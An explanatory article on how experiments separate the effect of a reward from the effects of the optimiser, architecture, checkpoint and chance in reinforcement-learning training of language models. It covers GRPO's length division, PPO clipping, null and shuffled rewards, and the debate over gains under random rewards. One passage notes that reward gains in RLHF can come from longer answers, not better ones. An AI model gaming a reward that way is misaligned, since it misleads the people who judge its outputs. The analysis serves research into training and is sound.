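# How experiments separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the optimiser and the architecture in training

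## What has to be separated, and why comparing before and after is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns to predict text. The score, or reward, may come from a second model fitted to human judgements, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks the answer, most often to a mathematics or programming problem, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

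Models often change during this training in ways that nobody wrote into the reward. Their answers may get longer, become less varied, or repeat a particular turn of phrase. The reward could be the cause, since people design it to shape behaviour, but the formulas that turn it into weight updates can also push behaviour in particular directions. The network's architecture and earlier training make some changes easier than others, and chance matters too, because two runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently. Researchers have to rule out these other causes before they can attribute a trait to the reward.

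### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Each round starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy generates several complete answers, called rollouts, and a checker or reward model gives each one a numerical reward. The training program compares each reward with a baseline to calculate an advantage, then uses the advantages to compute a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights. It moves them a little, and the updated policy generates the answers in the next round. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm, the policy generated 64 rollouts for each question and the program updated the weights once per round of sampling.

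The simplest formula for the gradient is REINFORCE. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the whole answer as a single action and write it as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, $R$ the reward and $b$ the baseline. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes this rollout more likely. The advantage that multiplies it, $R-b$, sets how far the weights move and whether they move along that direction or against it. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the average gradient unchanged and only reduces the noise in the gradient estimate.

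The reward enters this formula as one number for the whole answer, with no indication of which part earned it. If a correct solution ends with a needless recap, the update makes the recap more likely along with the solution. This should average out over many rollouts, some with a recap and some without, if recaps are unrelated to correctness, but it may not do so completely in a run of limited length.

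GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four answers earn the same reward, the numerator is zero and the advantages contribute nothing to the update. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator of its version of the formula to prevent division by zero.

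Programs often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them, and further steps can carry it too far. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deals with this by clipping. It tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximises

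$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still contributes its full gradient. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops PPO's value model, a second network that predicts the reward and serves as the baseline.

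Because the clipping limit is relative, it leaves likely tokens more absolute room to grow, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops it, while one with probability 0.01 can only reach 0.012. A safeguard against instability could therefore also affect what a model ends up saying. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice.

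Many programs add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. RLHF commonly subtracts this penalty from the reward, whereas *DeepSeekMath* includes it in the training objective as a separate term. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many RLVR programs now leave it out. When looking for causes, it is clearer to use "reward" only for the score from the checker or reward model, and to treat the penalty as an optimiser setting wherever the code puts it.

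"Optimiser" also covers two layers. The policy-gradient algorithm, such as REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO, turns rewards into a gradient, and the update rule turns the gradient into a change of weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps straight along the gradient, while Adam rescales the step for each weight according to previous gradients. Schulman and colleagues describe PPO as running with either SGD or, "usually for better performance, Adam", so "we trained with PPO" leaves the update rule unspecified. The policy-gradient algorithm can itself be divided. *OR Else* treats the way of estimating advantages and the clipped objective as separable choices, and replaces one while keeping the other.

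### The effect of a reward is a comparison

With these parts in place, the outcome of a training run can stand as a function:

$$B = f(R,\ O,\ N,\ C,\ D,\ s)$$

$B$ is a behaviour that can be measured after training, such as the average number of tokens in the answers to a fixed set of test questions. $R$ is the reward, $O$ is the optimiser with both its layers and all its settings, and $N$ is the architecture of the network. $C$ is the starting checkpoint, the saved weights from which the run begins, which contain everything the model learned earlier. $D$ is the data, which consists of the prompts and the format around them. The seed $s$ is the number that fixes the random draws, such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts.

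The effect of the reward is then a difference between two runs in which only the reward differs:

$$\Delta(R_1,R_0) = f(R_1,O,N,C,D,s) - f(R_0,O,N,C,D,s)$$

In practice one wants the average of this difference over several seeds. The definition compares two rewards, so the effect can't be calculated until someone has chosen the second. In an invented example, a run that rewards correct answers ends with answers of 900 tokens. The same run ends at 500 tokens with a coin flip as the reward, and at 350 with a reward for correctness minus a small penalty per token. The effect of rewarding correctness is then +400 tokens relative to the coin flip and +550 relative to the reward with the penalty. Both figures are correct, so a claim that the reward made the answers longer has to name the other reward. The coin flip is one kind of null reward, a reward with no information about the quality of the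 output. It makes a useful comparison because the difference then shows what the information in the real reward added.

Even with the same seed and everything except the reward held fixed, the two runs train on different text after the first update, because their policies then differ and generate different rollouts. This divergence results from the reward, so it is part of the reward's effect.

A confound is a second difference between two conditions that could explain the result as well as the intended one. Suppose one laboratory trains with PPO and a reward model, another trains with GRPO and an answer checker, and the second model writes longer answers. Both the reward and the optimiser differ, so we cannot tell from the comparison which of them mattered. Confounds can also come from the code that implements an algorithm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies popular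 PPO implementations that divide each answer's contribution by its length, although PPO's formula, as the paper writes it, contains no such division. An experimenter who relied on the algorithms' names would misjudge what had changed. Architecture and starting checkpoint are hard to separate because weights trained for one architecture do not generally fit another, so changing the architecture usually changes the training history too.

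### Three ways for answers to grow longer

Suppose a model's answers average 400 tokens before training and 900 after. At least three quite different things could have happened.

The simplest explanation is that longer answers earned more reward. A reward model might score long answers higher because the people whose judgements it was trained on preferred them. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites earlier work that attributed much of the reward gain in RLHF to longer answers, not better ones. With a checker that scores only the final result, longer answers can still earn more reward if the model solves more problems when it writes out more steps, because its correct rollouts will then tend to be longer.

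It is also possible that length had no effect on the reward, and that something else in training favoured some answers over others with the same score. GRPO in its original form could do this, because it divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In the earlier group of four, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token therefore gets a push of about −0.0029 in a wrong answer of 200 tokens, but only a quarter as much, about −0.0007, in one of 800 tokens. Both answers earned a reward of 0, yet the update discourages the long one less per token. Among correct answers, the same division strengthens the short ones most. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) both make this argument.

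The direction of the overall push then depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that low accuracy leads to longer answers and high accuracy to shorter ones. It also holds that the positive and negative contributions within a GRPO step generally balance, so the bias does not matter very much there. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* takes the bias more seriously and argues that it confounds the growth in length that many people read as a sign of better reasoning. The two papers agree that the bias exists but disagree about its size, and settling that requires a run without the division, because arithmetic on a single group cannot show how large the effect is.

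Finally, the answers might have grown longer under any reward at all. If they lengthen just as much when a coin flip decides every reward, information about quality cannot be the cause, because the rewards contained none. If the starting checkpoint can answer in several styles and the most likely one is long-winded, clipping might push the policy towards that style by leaving likely tokens more room to gain probability. The growth could also be due to chance, since a single run can drift without a systematic cause.

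Comparing the model before and after training shows the same increase, from 400 to 900 tokens, in all three cases. Other comparisons distinguish the cases, at least when only one cause acts.

| Why the answers grew | After training, against before | Coin flips in place of the real reward | No division by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers earned more reward | Longer | Growth disappears | Growth remains |
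| Length did not affect the reward; the division by length decided | Longer | Growth disappears | Growth disappears |
| Training lengthens answers under any reward | Longer | Growth remains | Growth remains |

In the middle row, a coin-flip reward gives positive and negative advantages to long and short answers alike, so the pushes from the division cancel on average and the growth disappears. Someone who ran only this comparison would correctly conclude that the real reward affected length, but might wrongly infer that it favoured long answers. Changing the optimiser is necessary to distinguish an effect on length from a preference for long answers.

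The "before" model has had no training of this kind, so comparing it with the trained model measures the combined effect of everything in training, not the effect of the reward alone. The starting score can also mislead. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show that some of Alibaba's Qwen base models score lower with the official chat template, the fixed text that wraps a question. When such a model improves during training, part of the gain may only be adaptation to the template.

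### Interactions, and the designs that follow

Several of these causes can act in the same case, and their effects need not simply add up. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. GRPO's division by length is a likely source of an interaction. With the same reward and optimiser, the division should push towards longer answers when training starts from a weak checkpoint that gets most problems wrong, and towards shorter answers when training starts from a strong checkpoint that gets most of them right. The effect of the reward on length would then depend on the starting checkpoint.

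Researchers use five main designs to take these influences apart:

- They replace the real reward with one that carries no information about the output, or break the link between real rewards and the rollouts that earned them, and see whether the trait still appears.
- They keep the reward and change the optimiser, in one of its layers or in a single setting such as the clipping range.
- They keep the reward and the optimiser and change the architecture or the starting checkpoint.
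- They repeat a run with different seeds, which shows how far apart two runs can land by chance.
- They measure the trait at many points during training, to see when it arises and whether it moves together with the reward.

A factorial experiment combines several of these changes, testing every reward with every optimiser or every starting checkpoint, to show whether the effect of one change depends on another.

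## Kinds of uninformative reward and what theory predicts for each

To find out whether the information in a reward caused a trait, an experimenter needs a second run whose reward lacks that information. Most ways of removing it introduce a confound because they also change something else about training. The comparison reward may differ from the real one in its rate (the share of rollouts that earn it) or its variance. It may also reflect prompt difficulty differently (rollouts for easy prompts earn the real reward more often) or change the size of the updates, which the reward affects through the advantages.

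The table compares seven candidate rewards, assuming GRPO and a real reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Update size" means the size of the advantages, the part of the update that the rewards control directly.

| Comparison reward | What it keeps | What it destroys | Null? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: the same number for every rollout | The prompts, the sampling and every force outside the reward | All variance, and so the whole reward-driven update; prompt difficulty | Yes |
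| Coin flip: 1 with a fixed probability, otherwise 0 | Some variance; the overall reward rate, if the experimenter matches it | The link to the outputs; prompt difficulty; the real update sizes | Yes |
| Shuffled within a prompt's group | Each prompt's reward rate, variance, update size and difficulty | Which rollout earned which reward | Yes, with a group baseline |
| Shuffled across prompts | The reward rate and variance of the whole batch | The link to the outputs; prompt difficulty; the update size for each prompt | Yes, with a group baseline |
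| Replayed from a paired run | The paired run's reward rate and variance at every step; its update sizes and prompt difficulty, if both runs group the same prompts in the same order | The link to the run's own outputs | Yes, if the runs sample independently |
| Fixed arbitrary rule, such as 1 for any answer containing a certain word | A consistent link between outputs and rewards | The link to correctness, unless the rule happens to correlate with it; the original rate, variance and update sizes | No |
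| Inverted: 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one | Variance, update size and all the information about correctness | The direction of every advantage; a reward rate of 30% becomes 70% | No |

Shuffling rewards within each group can have very different effects from shuffling them across prompts. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with four rollouts each, and the policy always solves the first and never solves the second. Under the real reward every advantage is zero, and shuffling within each group doesn't change that. Shuffling across the two prompts assigns four 1s and four 0s at random, so both groups will almost certainly contain a mixture and produce updates that the real reward would not have produced. Rewards assigned by coin flip can also produce such updates.

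Even shuffling rewards within groups matches the real run's reward rate only at the start, because a policy trained on real rewards usually comes to solve more problems than one trained on shuffled rewards. Replaying a paired run's rewards, known as yoking, keeps the rates equal throughout. The yoked run needs a different sampling seed from its partner. If both start from the same checkpoint with the same seed, they generate the same first batch, so the replayed rewards are correct for that batch, and in a fully deterministic program the yoked run repeats its partner's training.

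### Arbitrary and inverted rewards are learnable

A reward that is useless for the intended task can still train the policy to do something else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B whenever an answer contained the string "python". After 20 training steps, more than 99% of its answers reasoned in code. This rule would therefore be unsuitable as the uninformative control in a study of code-like reasoning, because it produces the behaviour being studied.

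An inverted reward is just as informative as the original. Wu and colleagues define it as 1 minus correctness, so a group with one correct answer in four receives 0, 1, 1 and 1 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer's advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73, and each wrong answer's from −0.58 to +0.58. Training should therefore lower accuracy. If accuracy rises anyway, some other effect has outweighed the reward's. This is a different finding from a rise under coin-flip rewards, which favour neither correct nor wrong answers.

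The usual term "spurious reward" covers both nulls and learnable rewards. Shao and colleagues apply it to coin flips and to a reward for matching incorrect labels. To collect these labels, they took the starting model's most common answer to each question and kept the questions where that answer was wrong. They suggest that the model could still learn something useful from these labels, because many are close to the right answer and because a rollout can match a label only if it contains an answer that the checker can extract.

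An uninformative reward can also become learnable by accident. Suppose a program flips a coin once for each distinct final answer and reuses the result. On a repeated prompt, "42" might then always earn 1 and "41" always earn 0, and a policy can learn this fixed rule. Flipping the coin again for every rollout avoids this.

*EFRame* (2025) describes a different weakness of constant rewards in real training. When all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, any small auxiliary reward determines the advantages. Suppose four answers get the same main reward but lose 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 points for length. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Penalties a tenth as large would give the same advantages, so a constant reward with even a small length penalty strongly rewards brevity.

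### Why the average update is zero

The zero average comes from a property of probabilities. Take one prompt $x$ and let the current policy write the rollouts itself, which is what "on-policy" means. The average direction that makes a sampled output more likely is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

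The probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely by the same total. When the reward $R$ does not depend on the output, and the baseline $b$ does not either, the average in the REINFORCE formula splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R-b]\cdot 0=0$$

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argue that every policy earns the same average reward when the reward is random, so no change to the weights can improve the expected reward. They conclude that the training curve should be flat when averaged over seeds.

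A second argument, specific to GRPO, still holds under more of the shortcuts used in real programs. It holds the texts of the rollouts in a group fixed and treats only the rewards as random. If chance alone decides which rollout gets which reward, every rollout has the same average advantage, which must be zero because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the average gradient is therefore zero even when the program samples from a distribution other than the policy's own, as many programs do, for instance by leaving out the least likely tokens. The argument also covers GRPO's division by length, because the lengths are fixed once the texts are.

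This also means that coin flips can't improve a model by reinforcing the correct answers it tends to give. If a model already solves most problems, most of the rollouts that a coin flip rewards will be correct, but as Shao and colleagues point out, so will most of the rollouts it penalises.

Under a constant reward $c$, the reward-driven part of the GRPO update vanishes because GRPO subtracts the mean reward as a baseline, which leaves every rollout with zero advantage. REINFORCE with no baseline instead multiplies the gradient of each rollout's log-probability by $c$. The resulting gradient is zero only on average, and individual updates still make the sampled rollouts more likely.

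The effect of shuffling rewards also depends on the baseline. In a uniform shuffle of four rewards, a rollout gets its own reward back a quarter of the time. With GRPO's group baseline this doesn't matter, because each rollout's advantage averages to zero over shuffles for any fixed set of texts. With a fixed baseline such as 0.5, the average gradient is a quarter of the real one, so the supposedly uninformative reward still trains the model in the right direction, but more slowly.

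### A shuffled group of four

Take again the group whose true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give the correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Now shuffle the four rewards at random. Each rollout, correct or not, gets the 1 with probability 1/4 and a 0 with probability 3/4, so its average advantage is

$$\tfrac14(+1.73)+\tfrac34(-0.58)\approx 0$$

Shuffling does not change the size of the advantages, whose mean square is still $\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13=1$. In any single step, the shuffled run therefore gets a full-strength update in a random direction, and the updates average to zero only over many shuffles.

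When a fair coin sets the reward, one in eight groups of four comes up all heads or all tails and produces no update, which lowers the average squared advantage to 0.875. With a biased coin, the pushes also average to zero but are distributed unevenly. Shao and colleagues tried a reward probability of 0.001 with 16 rollouts per prompt, so only about 1.6% of groups contain a reward. When there are only two possible rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a rewarded rollout as the square root of the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded rollouts, which is $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$ for the only rewarded rollout in a group of 16.

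Coin flips remove the answer checker's influence completely, whereas shuffling removes only part of it. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the checker in a coin-flip run with any other, even one that marks wrong answers as right, would not change the probabilities of the possible training runs. Any improvement must then have arisen without the reward indicating which answers were correct. In a shuffled run, the number of 1s in each group still depends on the checker, so the noise affects only prompts that the policy solves some of the time. Coin flips are therefore the cleaner null, although shuffling within groups more closely matches training with the real reward.

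The proof for coin-flip rewards covers only training, and information about the correct answers can still enter afterwards. If a researcher runs training eight times and reports the model with the best test score, that choice depends on the correct answers. Mao and colleagues show that the choice can add at most three bits of information, but a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a poor one.

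### What can still move the model

A model's weights can move even when the average gradient is zero, most obviously because noise accumulates. If each step moves the weights a distance $d$ in an independent random direction, 400 steps typically take them about $20d$ from the start, compared with $400d$ if every step were in the same direction. One run under a null reward can therefore end well above or below its starting score by chance, and the prediction of a flat curve applies only to the average of many runs.

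The noise has structure, too. For on-policy rollouts and a fair coin, Mao and colleagues derive its covariance at a given prompt, before any averaging over tokens, as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

where $G$ is the group size and $F$, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the policy's output probabilities respond to each direction of weight change. The weights wander furthest in the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive. Groups of four give about 1.76 times the variance of groups of eight if $F$ stays the same. $F$ also depends on the prompts, so changing the training questions changes where the noise goes, even when the coin is the same.

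Noise that averages to zero in the weights can still change behaviour on average. For example, a policy choosing between two options might give the first a probability of 0.8, computed from a score (the log-odds) of about 1.39. If a noisy update raises or lowers the score by 0.5 with equal chance, the probability becomes either 0.868 or 0.708. The average of the two is 0.788, slightly below the original 0.8. This second-order effect depends on the curvature of the behaviour as a function of the weights and grows with the square of the step size. Chen and colleagues show that, in a two-option policy without clipping, it lowers entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and raises it if the probability is above that. A null reward can therefore make a model's outputs more or less varied, depending on its initial probabilities.

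Adam computes each weight update by dividing a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, the updates would be almost the same size, so weak noise can move the weights about as far as strong noise. Adam does damp inconsistent gradients. With the common setting of 0.9 for the gradient average, pure noise produces updates about 0.23 times as large as a perfectly steady gradient would.

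The rescaling can also spoil the zero average, as Mao and colleagues note. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, and the sign of the gradient sets the direction. Suppose a weight affects only one rollout in the shuffled group of four. Three times out of four, the gradient makes that rollout less likely with a small push, and the other time it makes it more likely with a push three times as large. Adam's first step makes all these pushes the same size, so on average the rollout becomes less likely. With a fair coin, positive and negative advantages are equally common at every size, so the first step doesn't have this bias. Real networks share most of their weights across rollouts, so the size of the effect in a full training run is hard to predict from this example.

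Other forces act on the policy independently of the reward. Weight decay, which many programs combine with Adam, shrinks the weights slightly at each step. An entropy bonus, if a program uses one, pushes the policy towards more varied outputs. A KL penalty exerts no pull at the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and then opposes any movement away from the reference model.

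These terms have to be the same in both runs, but sometimes they aren't. Shao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of all their runs, partly because it would confound the analysis. Mao and colleagues used a reference-model term with a coefficient of 0.01 in their coin-flip runs and 0 in their runs with real rewards, so the two conditions differ in more than the reward. They also point out that their term, as implemented, does not have the gradient of a true KL penalty, because the reference model's probabilities enter it as constants and don't affect the update.

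### The arithmetic of clipping

With a clipping range of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops at 0.6 if the token started at 0.5, and at 0.012 if it started at 0.01. Under a random reward, the average update would be zero without clipping, but clipping can make it nonzero. While the ratio of a token's current probability to its starting probability is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the positive contributions and leaves the negative ones, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, clipping removes the negative contributions instead, so the average update raises it. Shao and colleagues derive this result and conclude that clipping tends to keep the ratio within this range.

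They then argue that the effect favours tokens that were already likely. A token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward push began, which is impossible, while for a token with probability 0.02 the push begins at 0.024. Likely tokens should therefore become more likely over time, along with the habits they belong to. In a toy problem with two equally good options, Oertell and colleagues did find that GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

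The limit applies to each round separately, however. A token whose probability began at 0.01 and rose by the full 20% every round would pass 0.5 after 22 rounds, so clipping slows the rise of unlikely tokens but doesn't prevent it. Clipping also normally does nothing when the program takes a single gradient step per batch, because the ratio is then exactly 1. But Mao and colleagues computed the old and new probabilities with the network in different modes, so small numerical discrepancies could have moved the ratios away from 1. How much clipping matters in practice has to be tested. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains they saw under random rewards to clipping, while Chen and colleagues calculate that it is too weak to provide a useful learning signal.

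### Constant and random rewards control for different things

A constant reward under GRPO removes the reward-driven update but leaves weight decay, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. If a training program uses none of these, the model should not change, so a constant-reward run is an easy way to check for bugs and hidden auxiliary rewards. Shao and colleagues ran this check by setting the reward probability to 0, and the model did not change. A random reward restores the reward-driven updates, but they carry no information about which responses are better. It also brings back the accumulated noise, second-order effects, Adam's rescaling and clipping that come with those updates.

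Suppose answers average 400 tokens before training. After training, the average over many seeds is 420 tokens with a constant reward, 500 with a coin-flip reward and 900 with the real reward. The first 20 tokens of growth come from causes other than the reward. The next 80 come from updates driven by an uninformative reward, and the last 400 come from replacing the coin flips with the real reward.

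An experimenter who ran only the constant reward would attribute 480 tokens to the real reward's information, even though coin flips also produce 80 of them. With only the coin-flip run, they would correctly attribute 400 tokens to that information, but couldn't tell whether the other 100 came from the noisy updates or from something like the entropy bonus. The split between 80 and 400 also depends on the coin's bias. Fair flips may produce larger or more frequent updates than the real reward did, and part of the 400 would then reflect that mismatch. Shuffling the real rewards within each group reduces the mismatch, which matters most when many prompts are so easy or so hard that the real reward rarely produces an update on them.

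## Training language models on random rewards: results and rival explanations

In June 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that a coin-flip reward had raised a model's accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, although such a reward should leave accuracy unchanged on average over many runs. Researchers have since disagreed about the cause of the gain, its size and how far it extends to other models.

### Large gains in one family of models

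Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and varied the reward. At each step, they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts and split these 1,024 rollouts into eight gradient updates. They tested the model mainly on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
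|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The same, using only questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

The incorrect-label run differs from the others in its prompts as well as its reward, because it used only questions that the starting model usually got wrong. The coin-flip run, which has no such confound, improved more slowly than the others. Coins with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001 also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, after accuracy initially fluctuated.

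On the 2024 edition of AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, training with coin-flip rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with ground-truth rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the model's release, ground-truth rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Two OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat with coin-flip rewards, format rewards and incorrect labels, and improved substantially only with ground-truth labels. Meta's Llama models often stayed flat or got worse, and Chen and colleagues report that the base Llama models reliably lost accuracy under random rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training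 of Language Models* (2026) cites a similar check by the developers of OLMo 3, in which the model's scores did not rise under random rewards either.

A full explanation therefore has to cover both what moves the model in a consistent direction when the rewards favour no answer, and why that movement raises accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math but not in OLMo 2.

### From prose to code

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time. The paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% as the accuracy of answers in prose, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. During training with rewards assigned by coin flip, the share of answers with code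 rose gradually to as much as 95.6%.

They also sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and at step 150. Multiplying the size of each group by its change in accuracy gives the net number of extra correct answers:

| Before → at step 150 | Ground truth: problems | Ground truth: extra correct | Coin flips: problems | Coin flips: extra correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
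| Code → code | 165 | +14 | 268 | −9 |
| Code → prose | 160 | +32 | 57 | +7 |
| Prose → code | 72 | +36 | 142 | +64 |
| Prose → prose | 103 | +62 | 33 | +16 |
| All | 500 | +144 | 500 | +78 |

Most of the gain from coin-flip rewards came from problems where the model switched from prose to code. Accuracy on those problems rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, while accuracy fell slightly on problems that the model answered in code both before and after training. Ground-truth rewards produced almost twice the gain, with the model using code less often than at the start. It used code on 325 problems before training, 237 after 150 steps of ground-truth rewards and 410 after 150 steps of coin-flip rewards.

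With ground-truth rewards, code use rose at first and then fell. It also rose in the coin-flip run, where the reward carried no information about correctness, so the early rise with ground-truth rewards is not enough to show that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to write code.

Shao and colleagues also tested directly whether code caused the higher accuracy, because sorting problems by what the model did afterwards cannot show this. They made every answer begin by announcing a solution in Python, without training the models further. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell by 21.6 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and by 19.4 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

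Another experiment rewarded an answer only if it met the usual criterion and did not contain the word "python". With this restriction, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-label reward still produced its usual gain on MATH-500, so writing code cannot be the only habit involved. Less repetition may be another, since a reward for avoiding repeated text also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. The experiment covered the ground-truth, format and incorrect-label rewards but not the coin-flip reward, so the evidence that code explains the coin-flip gain is less direct. It comes from the sorted problems and the prompting experiment.

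The habit of writing code explains well why the models differ. OLMo2-7B never wrote code on these problems, and a fine-tuned version wrote code 98% of the time but did worse with it than without. But the habit does not explain why coin-flip rewards would make code more common, because they penalise code as often as they reward it.

### Does clipping supply the push?

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which leaves likely tokens more room to gain probability. They tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways: deleting it from the code, enlarging the batch for each update so that every round had a single update, and reducing the number of rollouts per round to the same end. Coin-flip rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping but gave no robust improvement over 650 steps without it. The average probability of the sampled tokens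 also stayed roughly constant without clipping, instead of rising.

The two batch-size changes are confounded because they also cut the number of gradient updates to an eighth. With fewer updates, the model changes less and stays closer to its starting accuracy whether or not clipping matters. Removing clipping from the code avoids this problem, but the results of those runs varied greatly between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy without clipping.

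In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues called clipping a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 version, they state more confidently that GRPO has a clipping bias that can amplify habits learned in pretraining. They presented the work with the same explanation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Oertell and colleagues instead changed the whole policy-gradient algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with two algorithms that clip, PPO and GRPO, and two that don't, RLOO and REBEL. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. REBEL adjusts the policy until differences in log-probability between pairs of answers match the differences in their rewards.

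RLOO and REBEL improved accuracy with real rewards and left it flat with random ones, as theory predicts. PPO and GRPO, however, changed accuracy considerably with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

The advantage formulas alone are unlikely to explain the difference between RLOO and GRPO. For a group of $k$ rollouts, RLOO's advantage is

$$r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

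where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. This always has the same sign as GRPO's advantage. With coin flips in groups of 16, GRPO's is about twice as large, and Adam would remove much of that difference. Clipping is the obvious remaining suspect, although a comparison of whole algorithms cannot isolate it from other settings.

The opposite results from two GRPO seeds are hard to explain with Shao and colleagues' version of the clipping account. If clipping steadily favoured a useful habit that was already common, both seeds should have improved. Oertell and colleagues saw GRPO drift towards the more likely option in a two-option toy problem, which supports a bias of this kind. But in a language model, the bias acts on a very large number of token choices at once, and the noise may be larger than the bias.

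Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings and got the opposite result. They used the same model, training data, learning rate, group size and clipping range, and ran the training in verl, an open-source program, with its default prompt. Across several runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%.

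They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it, and concluded that clipping cannot provide a meaningful learning signal. The calculation doesn't settle the question, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under coin-flip rewards, the unclipped part points in a random direction at each update, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would be as large after about $17^2$ updates, or roughly 290, and Shao and colleagues' runs had 2,400. The real correction is surely less consistent than that, and the factor of 17 is a lower bound, so clipping may still be negligible.

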